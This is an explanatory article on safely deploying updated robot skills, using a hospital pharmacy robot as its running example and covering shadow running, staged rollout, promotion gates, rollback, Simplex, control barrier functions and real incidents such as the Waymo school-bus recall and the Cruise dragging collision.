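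Shadow running tests the skill with the hospital's own lamp, vials and orders, which no simulator reproduces exactly. It is particularly useful for checking the skill's choice of vial, because scanning the label immediately reveals the correct answer. It can also be used to measure how often the skill's start conditions hold and how often a failure detector would raise an alarm.

Shadow running can hide errors that accumulate, because the robot never carries out the new skill's actions. Suppose the new version would move the gripper two millimetres further left than the old one at every step. After ten steps under the new version's control, the gripper would be 20 millimetres off and might hit the neighbouring vial. In shadow running, the old version moves the gripper each time, so the new one always gets an image from the correct path, and the log contains only ten harmless-looking disagreements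 of two millimetres.

Ross and Bagnell's point about imitation learning applies here too. The log records disagreements only in situations that the old skill reaches, so a low count does not rule out a run in which the new skill's first mistake leads it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more. A disagreement is also not always an error, since a better version has to act differently from the old one in some situations.

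Some policies also use their own recent commands as input. When a new skill runs in shadow mode, the host can give it either the old skill's commands, which it did not choose, or its own, which the arm did not carry out. Either way, the input differs from what the new skill would receive if it controlled the arm.

The shadow skill also needs its own computer, so that its calculations can't delay the person detector while the arm is handling real vials.

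Engineers can reduce the main limitation by copying the live situation into a simulator and letting the new skill act there. The simulated vials then respond to the skill's movements, but only as accurately as the simulator models them.

### Giving a skill control in stages

Nobody can see what a skill's actions lead to until it controls the robot. Web companies often release software to a small share of users first and compare their results with everyone else's. Two skills can't move the same arm at once, but a company can use the new skill for every twentieth order, or start with one robot out of 100.

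The pharmacy could begin with vials of saline while the pharmacist watches, then add common drugs, and allow chemotherapy drugs last. This order limits the damage from an early fault, but success with saline is weak evidence that the robot can handle chemotherapy drugs if their vials are heavier or made of brown glass. The hospital should test those vials in the cell beforehand, filled with water.

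The timing of the host's switch between versions also matters. LITHE, a 2026 system, can replace the control program of a running robot without interrupting a loop that repeats 1,000 times a second. The pharmacy does not need that speed and can wait until the arm is at rest outside the cabinet with an empty gripper, a state from which both versions can start.

### A staged procedure in simulation

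In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin and colleagues combined these steps into one procedure for new versions of a skill:

1. Registration: the host stores the new version, but the planner cannot call it yet.
2. Compatibility checks: the host compares the new version with the old one and with the robot's rules.
3. Sandbox: the new version runs in isolation on ordinary tasks, then with noise, delays and failed tools, and finally in tests that try to provoke rule violations.
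4. Shadow running: the new version receives live inputs without control.
5. Activation: the host gives it control, sometimes with restrictions or only after a person approves.
6. Monitoring: the host watches for worse results and can restrict the skill, call a person or start a rollback.
7. Rollback and records: the host restores the old version if necessary and keeps a log of every decision.

A new version goes through four compatibility checks. The interface check compares inputs, outputs, start and end conditions, and required software. The policy check estimates how much of what the new version can do falls under the robot's existing rules. The behaviour check compares averages for success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recoveries. The recovery check looks at whether the host can still notice a failure, stop safely, use a substitute and return to the old version.

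The paper gives the example of an updated skill that grips 40 per cent harder and omits a check of the gripper's alignment. It succeeds more often and stays below the force limit, so a host that checked only those two things would approve it. But the anomaly rate rises from 5 to 18 per cent, and the rollback procedure relied on the omitted check.

Qin and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated arm with skills for grasping, aligning and placing. They wrote six sound updates and eight faulty ones for each skill. Two of the faulty updates changed the interface, two requested wider permissions, two behaved worse, and two were borderline. The compatibility checks accepted all the sound updates and rejected all the faulty ones except the two borderline cases, which later stages caught. Qin and colleagues report that the checks rejected 18 of 24 faulty updates, but the scores were identical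 for all three skills, so the test contained 14 different updates rather than 42.

The main comparison had 15 runs of six rounds each. These are the results of the final round, in per cent:

| | No updates | Immediate replacement | Staged procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 65.5 | 72.9 | 67.4 |
| Activations that led to unsafe behaviour | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule | 10.2 | 28.2 | 9.4 |

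The spread of the 60 per cent figure is consistent with nine runs with an unsafe activation and six without. Immediate replacement accepts every update, so its result depends mainly on the share of faulty updates the researchers supply, which was 57 per cent here. The difference would be much smaller with a supplier whose updates are usually sound. Zero unsafe activations in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18 per cent.

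Immediate replacement raised the success rate by 7.4 percentage points over no updates, and the staged procedure raised it by 1.9, about a quarter as much. These figures don't support Qin and colleagues' claims that the two methods have comparable success rates and that the staged procedure keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. With only 15 runs, the difference could be due to chance, but staging could also really reduce the benefit. In a pharmacy, a lower success rate would be easy to accept if immediate replacement were unsafe in most runs.

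In a separate test with simulated "live" inputs, the sandbox made 60 per cent of all detections and shadow running made 40 per cent. The sandbox missed every case in which a new version retried too often, because this happened only with live timing. One update can apparently count several times, since the sandbox alone made 48 detections per run and the screening test had only 42 updates. The 40 per cent is therefore not the share of faulty updates that would have got through without shadow running.

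### Weaknesses of the study

The same researchers designed the checks and the faults, and most of the faults match one of the checks. The sound updates were also unusually easy to recognise. Each one listed in the paper scored at least 0.997 out of 1 overall, while no listed faulty update scored above 0.963. When the researchers made the thresholds 10 per cent stricter, the checks caught every faulty update and still accepted every sound one. With thresholds 10 per cent looser, the checks caught only 37.5 per cent of the faulty updates.

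The paper defines the "false accept rate" as the share of faulty updates that the host activates. But in a test of three kinds of workplace, it reports false accept rates of 54 to 64 per cent and also reports that the host caught every faulty update. The accompanying text suggests that these figures count good updates that the host rejected. If so, the host rejected more than half of the good updates, although the screening test had rejected none of them.

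To estimate the value of each stage, Qin and colleagues compared the full procedure with versions that lacked one or more stages. They calculated six of the eight rows from existing logs instead of rerunning the experiment. By their estimate, unsafe activations would rise from 0 to 6.2 per cent without shadow running, 10.4 per cent without monitoring and 12.5 per cent without the sandbox. They write that they reran two of these versions and found differences of less than two points, but elsewhere they list reruns of the same two versions as future work.

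It is also unclear how much physics the main comparison included. The paper names PyBullet, a physics simulator, as the test platform. However, the paper's table of computing times gives 89 milliseconds for one complete run of the comparison, while checking a single update in PyBullet takes two to five seconds. The main figures may therefore come from a simpler numerical model of the tasks.

### Promotion gates for trained networks

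A promotion gate is a test that a new version must pass before it replaces the current one. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin and colleagues also tested a gate on trained networks, again in simulation and on a single task, two-armed peg insertion. They trained their modules in four separate runs of 13 rounds. In three rounds of each run, they damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights. The gate ran each version 30 times and accepted the new one if its average reward was at most 10 per cent lower than the current one's.

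The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions. This was almost certain in advance, because the researchers had chosen enough noise to lower the reward by 16 to 36 per cent, well beyond the gate's limit. The more informative result is that it also rejected nine of the 40 versions without added noise, or 22.5 per cent, all from two of the four training runs. Nobody knows how many of those nine were good, because ordinary training can also make a network worse. Still, a supplier who used this gate would sometimes have to discard half of the new versions or test them further.

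Without the gate, the damaged versions went into use and the average reward fell by 14.5 per cent. Another round of training usually reversed the drop.

The researchers also tried accepting every version and rolling back if the reward fell more than 15 per cent below the median of the last three rounds. This rollback detector detected nine of the 12 damaged versions and raised no false alarms. All three misses occurred in the same training run, where the reward fell by 6.0 to 13.4 per cent, too little to trigger a rollback. In a further test with less noise, the detector missed every version whose reward fell by less than 15 per cent.

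A 15 per cent limit on an overall score is far too lenient for rare, serious errors. Suppose a new vial skill picks the wrong vial in 10 of 1,000 attempts instead of 1 in 1,000. Its success rate falls by less than one percentage point, which is too little to trigger the detector, but at 200 picks a day the robot now takes two wrong vials daily.

Both rules also compare each version only with recent ones. If five updates in a row each lower the reward by 9 per cent, the gate may accept all of them, and the skill ends up at

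0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62

or 62 per cent of its original reward. Comparing each update with a fixed older version as well would reveal this gradual loss.

Independent evidence is scarce. Qin and colleagues describe AgenticRobotics, a system that accepts a retrained policy only on recorded evidence and measures how often it wrongly promotes one. Its gate chooses between versions during development, and they report no way to undo a bad choice once the robot is in use. They also mention a survey of humanoid robots that improve themselves after delivery. The survey recommends a sequence of gates under human supervision, but notes that no benchmark exists specifically for such robots.

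### Checks on skills written as code

If an AI agent writes a skill as code, another agent can read it and try it out. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that repair failed robot programs and save useful repairs as skills. In one simulated task, the robot could see a radio on a table but could not drive to it. The robot's target position was within about 20 centimetres of the table edge, so the planner rejected it to avoid a collision. A coding agent wrote a routine that tries several directions of approach.

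Before such a skill enters the shared library, a fresh agent uses it to attempt the original task from several starting arrangements and marks each entry as sound, defective or untested. A coordinating agent checks that the code uses only permitted commands, and admits the skill only if the fresh agent reproduced the success.

This check protects the library from an agent that is wrong about its own success, but it repeats the task that produced the skill. The library also stores advice, sometimes with a short piece of sample code, which later agents use to write new programs. The code that moves the robot may therefore differ from the code that passed the check. On unfamiliar longer tasks in simulation, agents with a library from earlier tasks succeeded 31 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for earlier coding agents. Passing the check does not guarantee that a skill will succeed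 on a new task.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs, a system that practises tasks it sets itself. One of its agents screens code for unsafe patterns before the code runs. A new skill starts as "experimental" and becomes "verified" after repeated successes. After repeated failures it becomes "deprecated", and the system hides it from the planner. The system stops updating these labels when it moves from practice to assigned tasks, so a verified skill keeps its label even if it begins to fail. Practice takes place in simulation. The skills raised success rates by 20.6 percentage points in one of the practice simulators and by 8.8 points on real robots, though the two tests used different tasks and different agents.

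*META-Robot* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the whole task after major repairs and retests a skill if its code or conditions of use change. It also uses changes in motor torque and a test lift to check whether the gripper has picked up a thin towel, which a camera can't confirm. A similar check could show whether the pharmacy robot is holding a vial.

A robot can reproduce a success and still do harm along the way, for example to neighbouring vials. Counting only harm is also misleading, because a robot that never moves would get a perfect score. The group behind the promotion gate counted only harm when it evaluated its own safety filter.

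### What rollback cannot restore

Rolling back a website removes most effects of a bad update, but a robot's old skill has to start work in whatever state the new one has left. If the new vial-handling skill crushes a vial, the host can reload the old weights in seconds, but the broken glass and the drug are still on the shelf. If the wrong drug has already reached a patient, rolling back only prevents further mistakes.

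Rollback also hands control from one version of a skill to another. The new version may fail while the arm is inside the cabinet holding a vial, but the old version is designed to start with an empty gripper. The host needs a separate routine to put the vial down and withdraw the arm before the old version can start.

Rolling back to the old skill may not restore the earlier behaviour if other parts of the robot have changed. If a technician moved the wrist camera for the new version, for example, the old weights would receive images from a different angle. The hospital would have to restore the camera position, the settings and the planner's list of skills as well as the weights. It should record all of these before each update and test the rollback once in the fenced cell.

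In *Governed Capability Evolution*, about 80 per cent of rollbacks restored a safe, working state. Qin and colleagues tested noisy sensors, a change in the objects' positions, delayed motors and all three together, and success rates ranged from 78 to 82 per cent. They acknowledge that their simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, which a real arm holding a vial can't do. Some rollbacks may have failed because the disturbance was still there after the old version of the skill was back in place.

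### Waymo and the school buses

In December 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, recalled the software of about 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a bus shows flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or more than one a week. It reported that at least five occurred after Waymo said it had updated the software. The company knew of no injuries.

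Waymo said that a software problem had contributed to the violations, but did not say in its announcement which release introduced it. The fault may have arrived with an update, or it may have existed for much longer and been noticed only when more of the cars drove near schools. The recall therefore clearly shows that testing missed a fault, but not that an update broke something that used to work.

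Waymo could have fixed the fault by returning to the previous release only if a recent release had caused it. If every earlier release had the same fault, the company could only restrict the cars or write a correction. The violations after the first update suggest that the correction was difficult to get right. In January 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

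Outsiders also played a large part in finding the fault. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations. A monitor that counts crashes, sudden braking and completed trips would miss them, because a car can pass a stopped bus and still deliver its passenger on time without a crash. Similarly, checking whether the pharmacy robot's gripper is full can't detect a wrong vial.

Shadow running is well suited to finding this kind of fault because it exposes wrong decisions before they have consequences. The log would show that the human driver waited behind the bus when the software would have driven on. This works only if the recorded trips include enough stopped buses, and trips during the school holidays would include almost none.

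## Safety limits on an active skill

If the host system can prevent the vial skill's harmful movements, nobody has to predict every movement. For example, the host might never let the arm move faster than 25 centimetres per second while the pharmacist is within reach. This limit would apply equally to the supplier's first network, a retrained version and a skill from another company. A safety envelope is a set of limits on speed, force, position or action that the host enforces whatever the skill proposes.

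*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that such limits are no harder to verify for a more complex skill, and that engineers need not verify them again when the skill changes. This is a great advantage for a robot that keeps receiving new skills. The paper adds that the limits should increase confidence in a system's safety, but that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

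The case for safety envelopes has three premises:

1. Engineers can specify the harmful states.
2. The robot can sense in time that it is approaching one.
3. A safe action is always available at that point.

If all three are true, the host can prevent the harm without knowing what the skill will do next.

### Three robots

The premises hold well for the pharmacy robot's arm and the cabinet door. An engineer can define the door as a region of space, the joint encoders show where the arm is, and the arm can stop while the gripper keeps its hold. The premises hold less well for a cracked vial. The engineer can limit the grip force to five newtons, but a vial with a fine scratch may break at three, and no sensor on the robot detects the scratch.

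A walking humanoid can usually sense a fall early, because its motion sensors measure how fast the body is tipping. The difficulty is finding a safe action, since cutting the power makes the robot collapse. It has to step in the direction of the fall. In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on a light leg and ignores the time a step takes, the foot must land at a distance of

speed × √(height ÷ 9.8)

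where the speed is that of the body as it passes over the standing foot, and the height is that of its centre of mass. At a height of 0.7 metres, a push to half a metre per second requires a step of 13 centimetres, and a push to 2 metres per second requires 53. If the robot's longest step is 40 centimetres, it can't recover above about 1.5 metres per second. The host therefore has to intervene before the body reaches that speed, and a hard enough push leaves it no safe action at all.

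All three premises are doubtful for a surgical robot that is holding a bleeding vessel closed. Too much force tears the tissue and too little lets it bleed, and both limits differ from patient to patient. Blood may cover the camera, and a force sensor outside the body measures friction along the instrument as well as the force on the tissue. Holding still is safer than letting go, but the tissue moves as the patient breathes, so an instrument that freezes may pull on it. The fallback would have to hold the vessel with a steady force until a surgeon takes over.

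### Switching to a trusted controller

A robot can be in an allowed state and still be certain to do harm. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit it yet but can no longer avoid it. The host must therefore keep the robot in recoverable states, where a safe action can still prevent harm.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Crenshaw (2008), it switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so the system gains the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second.

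Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A program can use a fast sorting routine that nobody has verified, check its output, and sort the list again with a slow but proven routine if the output is wrong. A robot can't try again like this after crushing a vial, so the check has to come before the movement. At each step, the host does the following:

1. The skill proposes a command.
2. A monitor calculates the state to which this command would lead.
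3. If that state is recoverable, the command goes to the motors.
4. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

If the robot starts in a recoverable state, it stays in one. A command passes only if the next state is recoverable, and the trusted controller, when it takes over, keeps the robot in recoverable states.

Suppose the pharmacy robot's base drives towards a wall at 1 metre per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and checks its state every tenth of a second. The distance it needs to stop is

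speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 1² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.5 metres

At 60 centimetres from the wall, the driving skill outputs a command to keep going. The monitor accepts it because the remaining 50 centimetres would be just enough to stop. At 50 centimetres, the skill outputs the same command, but this would leave only 40, so the trusted controller brakes instead. The base stops just as it reaches the wall.

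In practice, the switch has to come earlier. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common margin, which depends on how fast the state can change and the length of the time step. Late sensor data require a further margin, because if the position arrives 160 milliseconds late, the base travels another 16 centimetres before the monitor can react.

The trusted controller doesn't have to be able to do the skill's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. For the vial skill, the trusted controller only has to stop the arm, keep hold of any vial and wait, which an engineer can program and verify without a neural network. But like any hand-off, the switch can fail if the skill leaves the arm in a state the trusted controller can't work from. The trusted controller must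 therefore work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, including one in which the fingers have half closed on a vial's neck.

The recoverable states of a base in front of a wall are easy to calculate, but those of an arm with seven joints in a crowded cabinet are much harder. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the host simulates the fallback at every step and accepts the skill's command only if the fallback could still reach a known safe state afterwards. The result depends on the simulation's accuracy, and errors grow as the simulation runs further ahead.

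*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses such checks so that the fallback does not have to be verified in advance. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though they occasionally gave unsafe commands. If an unverified fallback fails to find a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed the check.

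When the estimated set of recoverable states is too small, the monitor interrupts the skill unnecessarily. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, address this by having the host select from several trusted controllers according to the situation. They report that their system stayed safe when they injected faults, and that it protected a mobile robot whose main controller was trained by imitation learning.

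Engineers must also decide when the skill gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that in the traditional design, the trusted controller keeps control permanently. If the pharmacy robot returned control to the skill immediately, the vial network would receive almost the same image as before and might propose the same movement, so the arm could jerk back and forth in front of the door. Phan and colleagues retrain the network after the trusted controller takes over, then let it resume. In a hospital, this would mean using an untested version of the skill.

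### Changing a command as little as possible

A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that every command must meet:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that increases with h and is zero when h is zero. The simplest choice is γ × h, where γ is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the boundary, the more slowly the condition lets it approach. At the boundary, h must not decrease.

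For the base in front of the wall, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = distance − speed² ÷ (2 × maximum deceleration)

With a maximum deceleration of 1 metre per second squared and γ = 1 per second, the condition becomes

acceleration ≤ h ÷ speed − 1

The table shows what this means for a base moving at 1 metre per second:

| Distance to the wall (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
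|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |

If the driving skill proposes a constant speed, its commanded acceleration is zero. The filter leaves this command unchanged at 2 metres from the wall but replaces it with gentle braking at 0.9 metres. The Simplex monitor would have braked only at about half a metre, and as hard as possible.

With several motors, the filter selects the permitted command closest to the one the skill proposed. Suppose the vial skill commands the gripper to move forward at 30 centimetres per second and up at 20, but the barrier function allows only 10 forward, towards the cabinet door. The filter then passes on 10 forward and 20 up. The gripper avoids the door but follows a steeper path than the skill proposed. The next camera image may then be unlike any in the demonstrations, so the filter can cause a distribution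 shift while preventing a collision.

Barrier functions also work for robots that can't simply stop. Ames and colleagues simulated a two-legged robot walking across stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres means a fall. They defined two circles for each step, and the moving foot landed on the stone as long as it stayed inside one circle and outside the other.

The proof behind a barrier function holds only for a mathematical model of the robot. If the pharmacy floor is wet and the base can brake at only half the assumed rate, it will reach the wall at about 0.7 metres per second if it follows the table to its last row. Noise and small errors are less serious, because the barrier condition drives the robot back towards the safe set if it leaves.

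A filter can also leave the robot permanently stuck. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes this side effect. For example, if a box stands between the gripper and the vial, the skill may keep commanding the arm to move straight ahead while the filter keeps blocking that movement, so the arm stays in front of the box indefinitely.

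### Limits that belong to the arm

Some limits depend only on the robot's body, so its manufacturer can build them in once for all skills. Suppose a joint can turn to 170 degrees, and the host limits its speed to twice the remaining angle per second. At 160 degrees the joint may move at 20 degrees per second, and at 169 degrees at only 2. It slows down before the stop whether the command comes from a recorded dance or a VLA. A 2026 *Science Robotics* paper from Lausanne takes this approach, building in a robot's joint limits independently of any skill.

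The premises are easy to meet for joint limits because the manufacturer knows the limits exactly, every joint has a sensor, and slowing one joint of a fixed arm is usually safe. But the benefit is narrow, since an arm can stay within all its joint limits and still knock three vials off the shelf.

### A filter that stopped the robot

Qin and colleagues tested a safety filter in simulation in their study of evolving skill modules, and counted how often the robot broke a rule. They ran 50 episodes per task with the filter and 50 without, and added bursts of deliberately unsafe commands to both. On the five tasks with one arm, the filter cut violations by 98 to 100 per cent:

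| Task | Policy | Violations without filter | Violations with filter | Commands replaced by zero (per cent) | Success without / with filter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | random | 7,806 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Place | random | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Stack | trained | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Fit a nut | random | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0 | 0 / 0 |
| Sort three objects | random | 8,847 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 / 0 |
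| Insert a peg with two arms | trained | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1 | 2 / 0 |

The filter achieved this by stopping the robot. Its keep-out zone was 10 centimetres wide, and the program widened it by 8 centimetres on each side. The resulting square, 26 centimetres across, lay in the middle of the area where the arm had to work. Whenever the gripper was inside the square, the filter replaced the entire command with zeros, even if the command would have moved the gripper out.

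Five of the six tasks had a success rate of zero without the filter, and four of those five used untrained networks that moved at random. Only peg insertion succeeded at all without it, in one episode out of 50 (2 per cent). These success rates therefore do not show that the filter ruined six working skills. The share of commands that the filter discarded is much stronger evidence that no skill could have worked under it.

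The filter had other faults too. In the original evaluation program, the filter never received the gripper's real position and used the centre of the keep-out zone instead, so it blocked every command. Qin and colleagues corrected this for the results in the table, but the badly placed zone was still enough to paralyse the robot. The software's "force limit" was a second speed limit and didn't measure force. On the two-armed task, the filter monitored only the first arm, which helps explain why almost two thirds of the violations remained.

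Nobody noticed the paralysis at first because the original evaluation recorded violations, blocked commands and computing time, but not whether the robot completed its task. Qin and colleagues suggest checking that the limits allow a movement known to be good and that the position the filter receives matches the robot's real one.

### Measuring safety and completion together

Computer scientists distinguish safety, which means that bad things don't happen, from liveness, which means that good things eventually happen. A filter can improve safety while reducing liveness, so an evaluation has to measure both.

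Separate averages for task completion and collision avoidance still don't show how often a robot achieves both in the same run. If it completes 80 per cent of its runs and avoids collisions in 80 per cent, it may do both in anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which tests a filter for VLAs, therefore also reports a "safe-success rate", the share of runs that the robot completes without a collision. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) counts collisions and timeouts separately for robots that navigate by camera, so if a filter avoided people by keeping the robot still, the timeouts would show it.

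Recent results suggest that a safety filter for a VLA need not reduce task success. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) built a barrier function from sensor data while the robot was running and applied it to the whole arm and any object in the gripper. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO tasks with added obstacles. With the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 91.2 per cent of runs, up from 23.1 per cent without it, and completed more tasks. *VLSA* (2025), which reports collisions, success and execution time for a similar filter, offers an explanation: a collision in a cluttered scene often makes the task fail.

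Even with the filter of Wilkinson and colleagues, the robot collided in almost 9 per cent of runs. Barrier functions guarantee no collisions, but only if the robot knows where the obstacles are and the model of its movement is correct. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares filters that receive the true positions of obstacles with filters that have to infer them from images. Those with the true positions always completed more tasks and had similar or fewer collisions. On two tasks, collision rates remained high for the filters that used images. For a learned skill in a real room, the second condition may therefore be harder to meet than the first.

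### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching about 12 kilometres per hour.

In January 2024, Cruise published a report on the accident that it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to Exponent, the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. The software's fallback after a side impact was to pull over. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking what had happened.

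Pulling over is often sensible, because a car that stays in its lane may be hit from behind or block an ambulance. Here it was dangerous because the software had misread the situation. Cruise recalled the software of 950 cars and told the US road-safety regulator in its recall notice that the cars might try to pull over when they should remain stationary. A fallback, like a skill, should start only under certain conditions, and the robot can misjudge whether those conditions hold.

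Hobbs and colleagues report that the developers of Auto GCAS, a system that pulls F-16 fighter jets out of dives, ranked its requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". The system doesn't start a recovery if a component it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation sensor could otherwise make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. It also stays inactive during landing and refuelling.

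The pharmacy robot needs similar exceptions. Withdrawing the arm from the cabinet is a reasonable fallback after a failed grasp, but not if the pharmacist's sleeve has caught on the gripper. If the robot can't determine whether the sleeve is caught, it should keep the arm still and call her.

### Harm without a dangerous movement

The robot can give a patient the wrong drug without breaking any physical limit. It may approach the wrong vial slowly, grip it with two newtons and place it gently in the tray. Whether this harms the patient depends on the prescription, not on the arm's speed or position.

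The hospital can instead limit the action so that the gripper can open over the tray only if the scanned label matches the order. This prevents many mistakes, but not those where the doctor's order is wrong or the manufacturer mislabelled the vial.

Other harms result from a series of actions that are each permitted. Suppose a vial may spend at most 30 minutes in total outside the refrigerator, and the robot takes it out four times for ten minutes each. Each removal is within the limit, but together they add up to 40 minutes. The host can prevent this only if someone has set it up in advance to keep a record for each vial.

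A filter that only blocks commands also can't help a patient whose medicine never arrives. The hospital would need a delivery deadline, an alarm that sounds when the deadline is missed, and a person who can fetch the vial.

### A person at the stop button

Suppose the pharmacist watching the robot needs one second to notice a wrong movement and press the stop button. At half a metre per second, the arm travels 50 centimetres in that time, which is more than the depth of most cabinets. The pharmacist therefore can't protect neighbouring vials from a sudden movement unless the robot moves very slowly. At the same speed, a filter that checks the arm 200 times a second acts after 2.5 millimetres if its sensor data are up to date.

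Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a person noticed the danger but could not avert it. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

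People can contribute more when the robot can wait. The pharmacist can decide whether the vial skill should continue after the trusted controller has taken over. She can also notice harm that nobody specified, such as a leaking vial, and check each label before a tray leaves the pharmacy. At ten seconds per vial, checking 200 vials a day takes about 33 minutes. The check adds protection only if she reads the label herself, because she will repeat the scanner's mistakes if she only looks for its green light.

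Being able to switch off the Auto GCAS safety system helped F-16 pilots trust it, but one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore made it wait until an alert pilot would already have reacted. Staff may also disable a filter that keeps stopping the pharmacy robot for no reason, and the vial skill will then run without limits.

Remote supervision has similar constraints. If each of 100 pharmacy robots raises 12 alarms a day and each alarm takes two minutes to resolve, the company needs 40 hours of human work a day, or five people on eight-hour shifts. If a faulty update causes alarms on all 100 robots at once, those five people can attend to only five at a time, and the other 95 need a fallback that stays safe while they wait.
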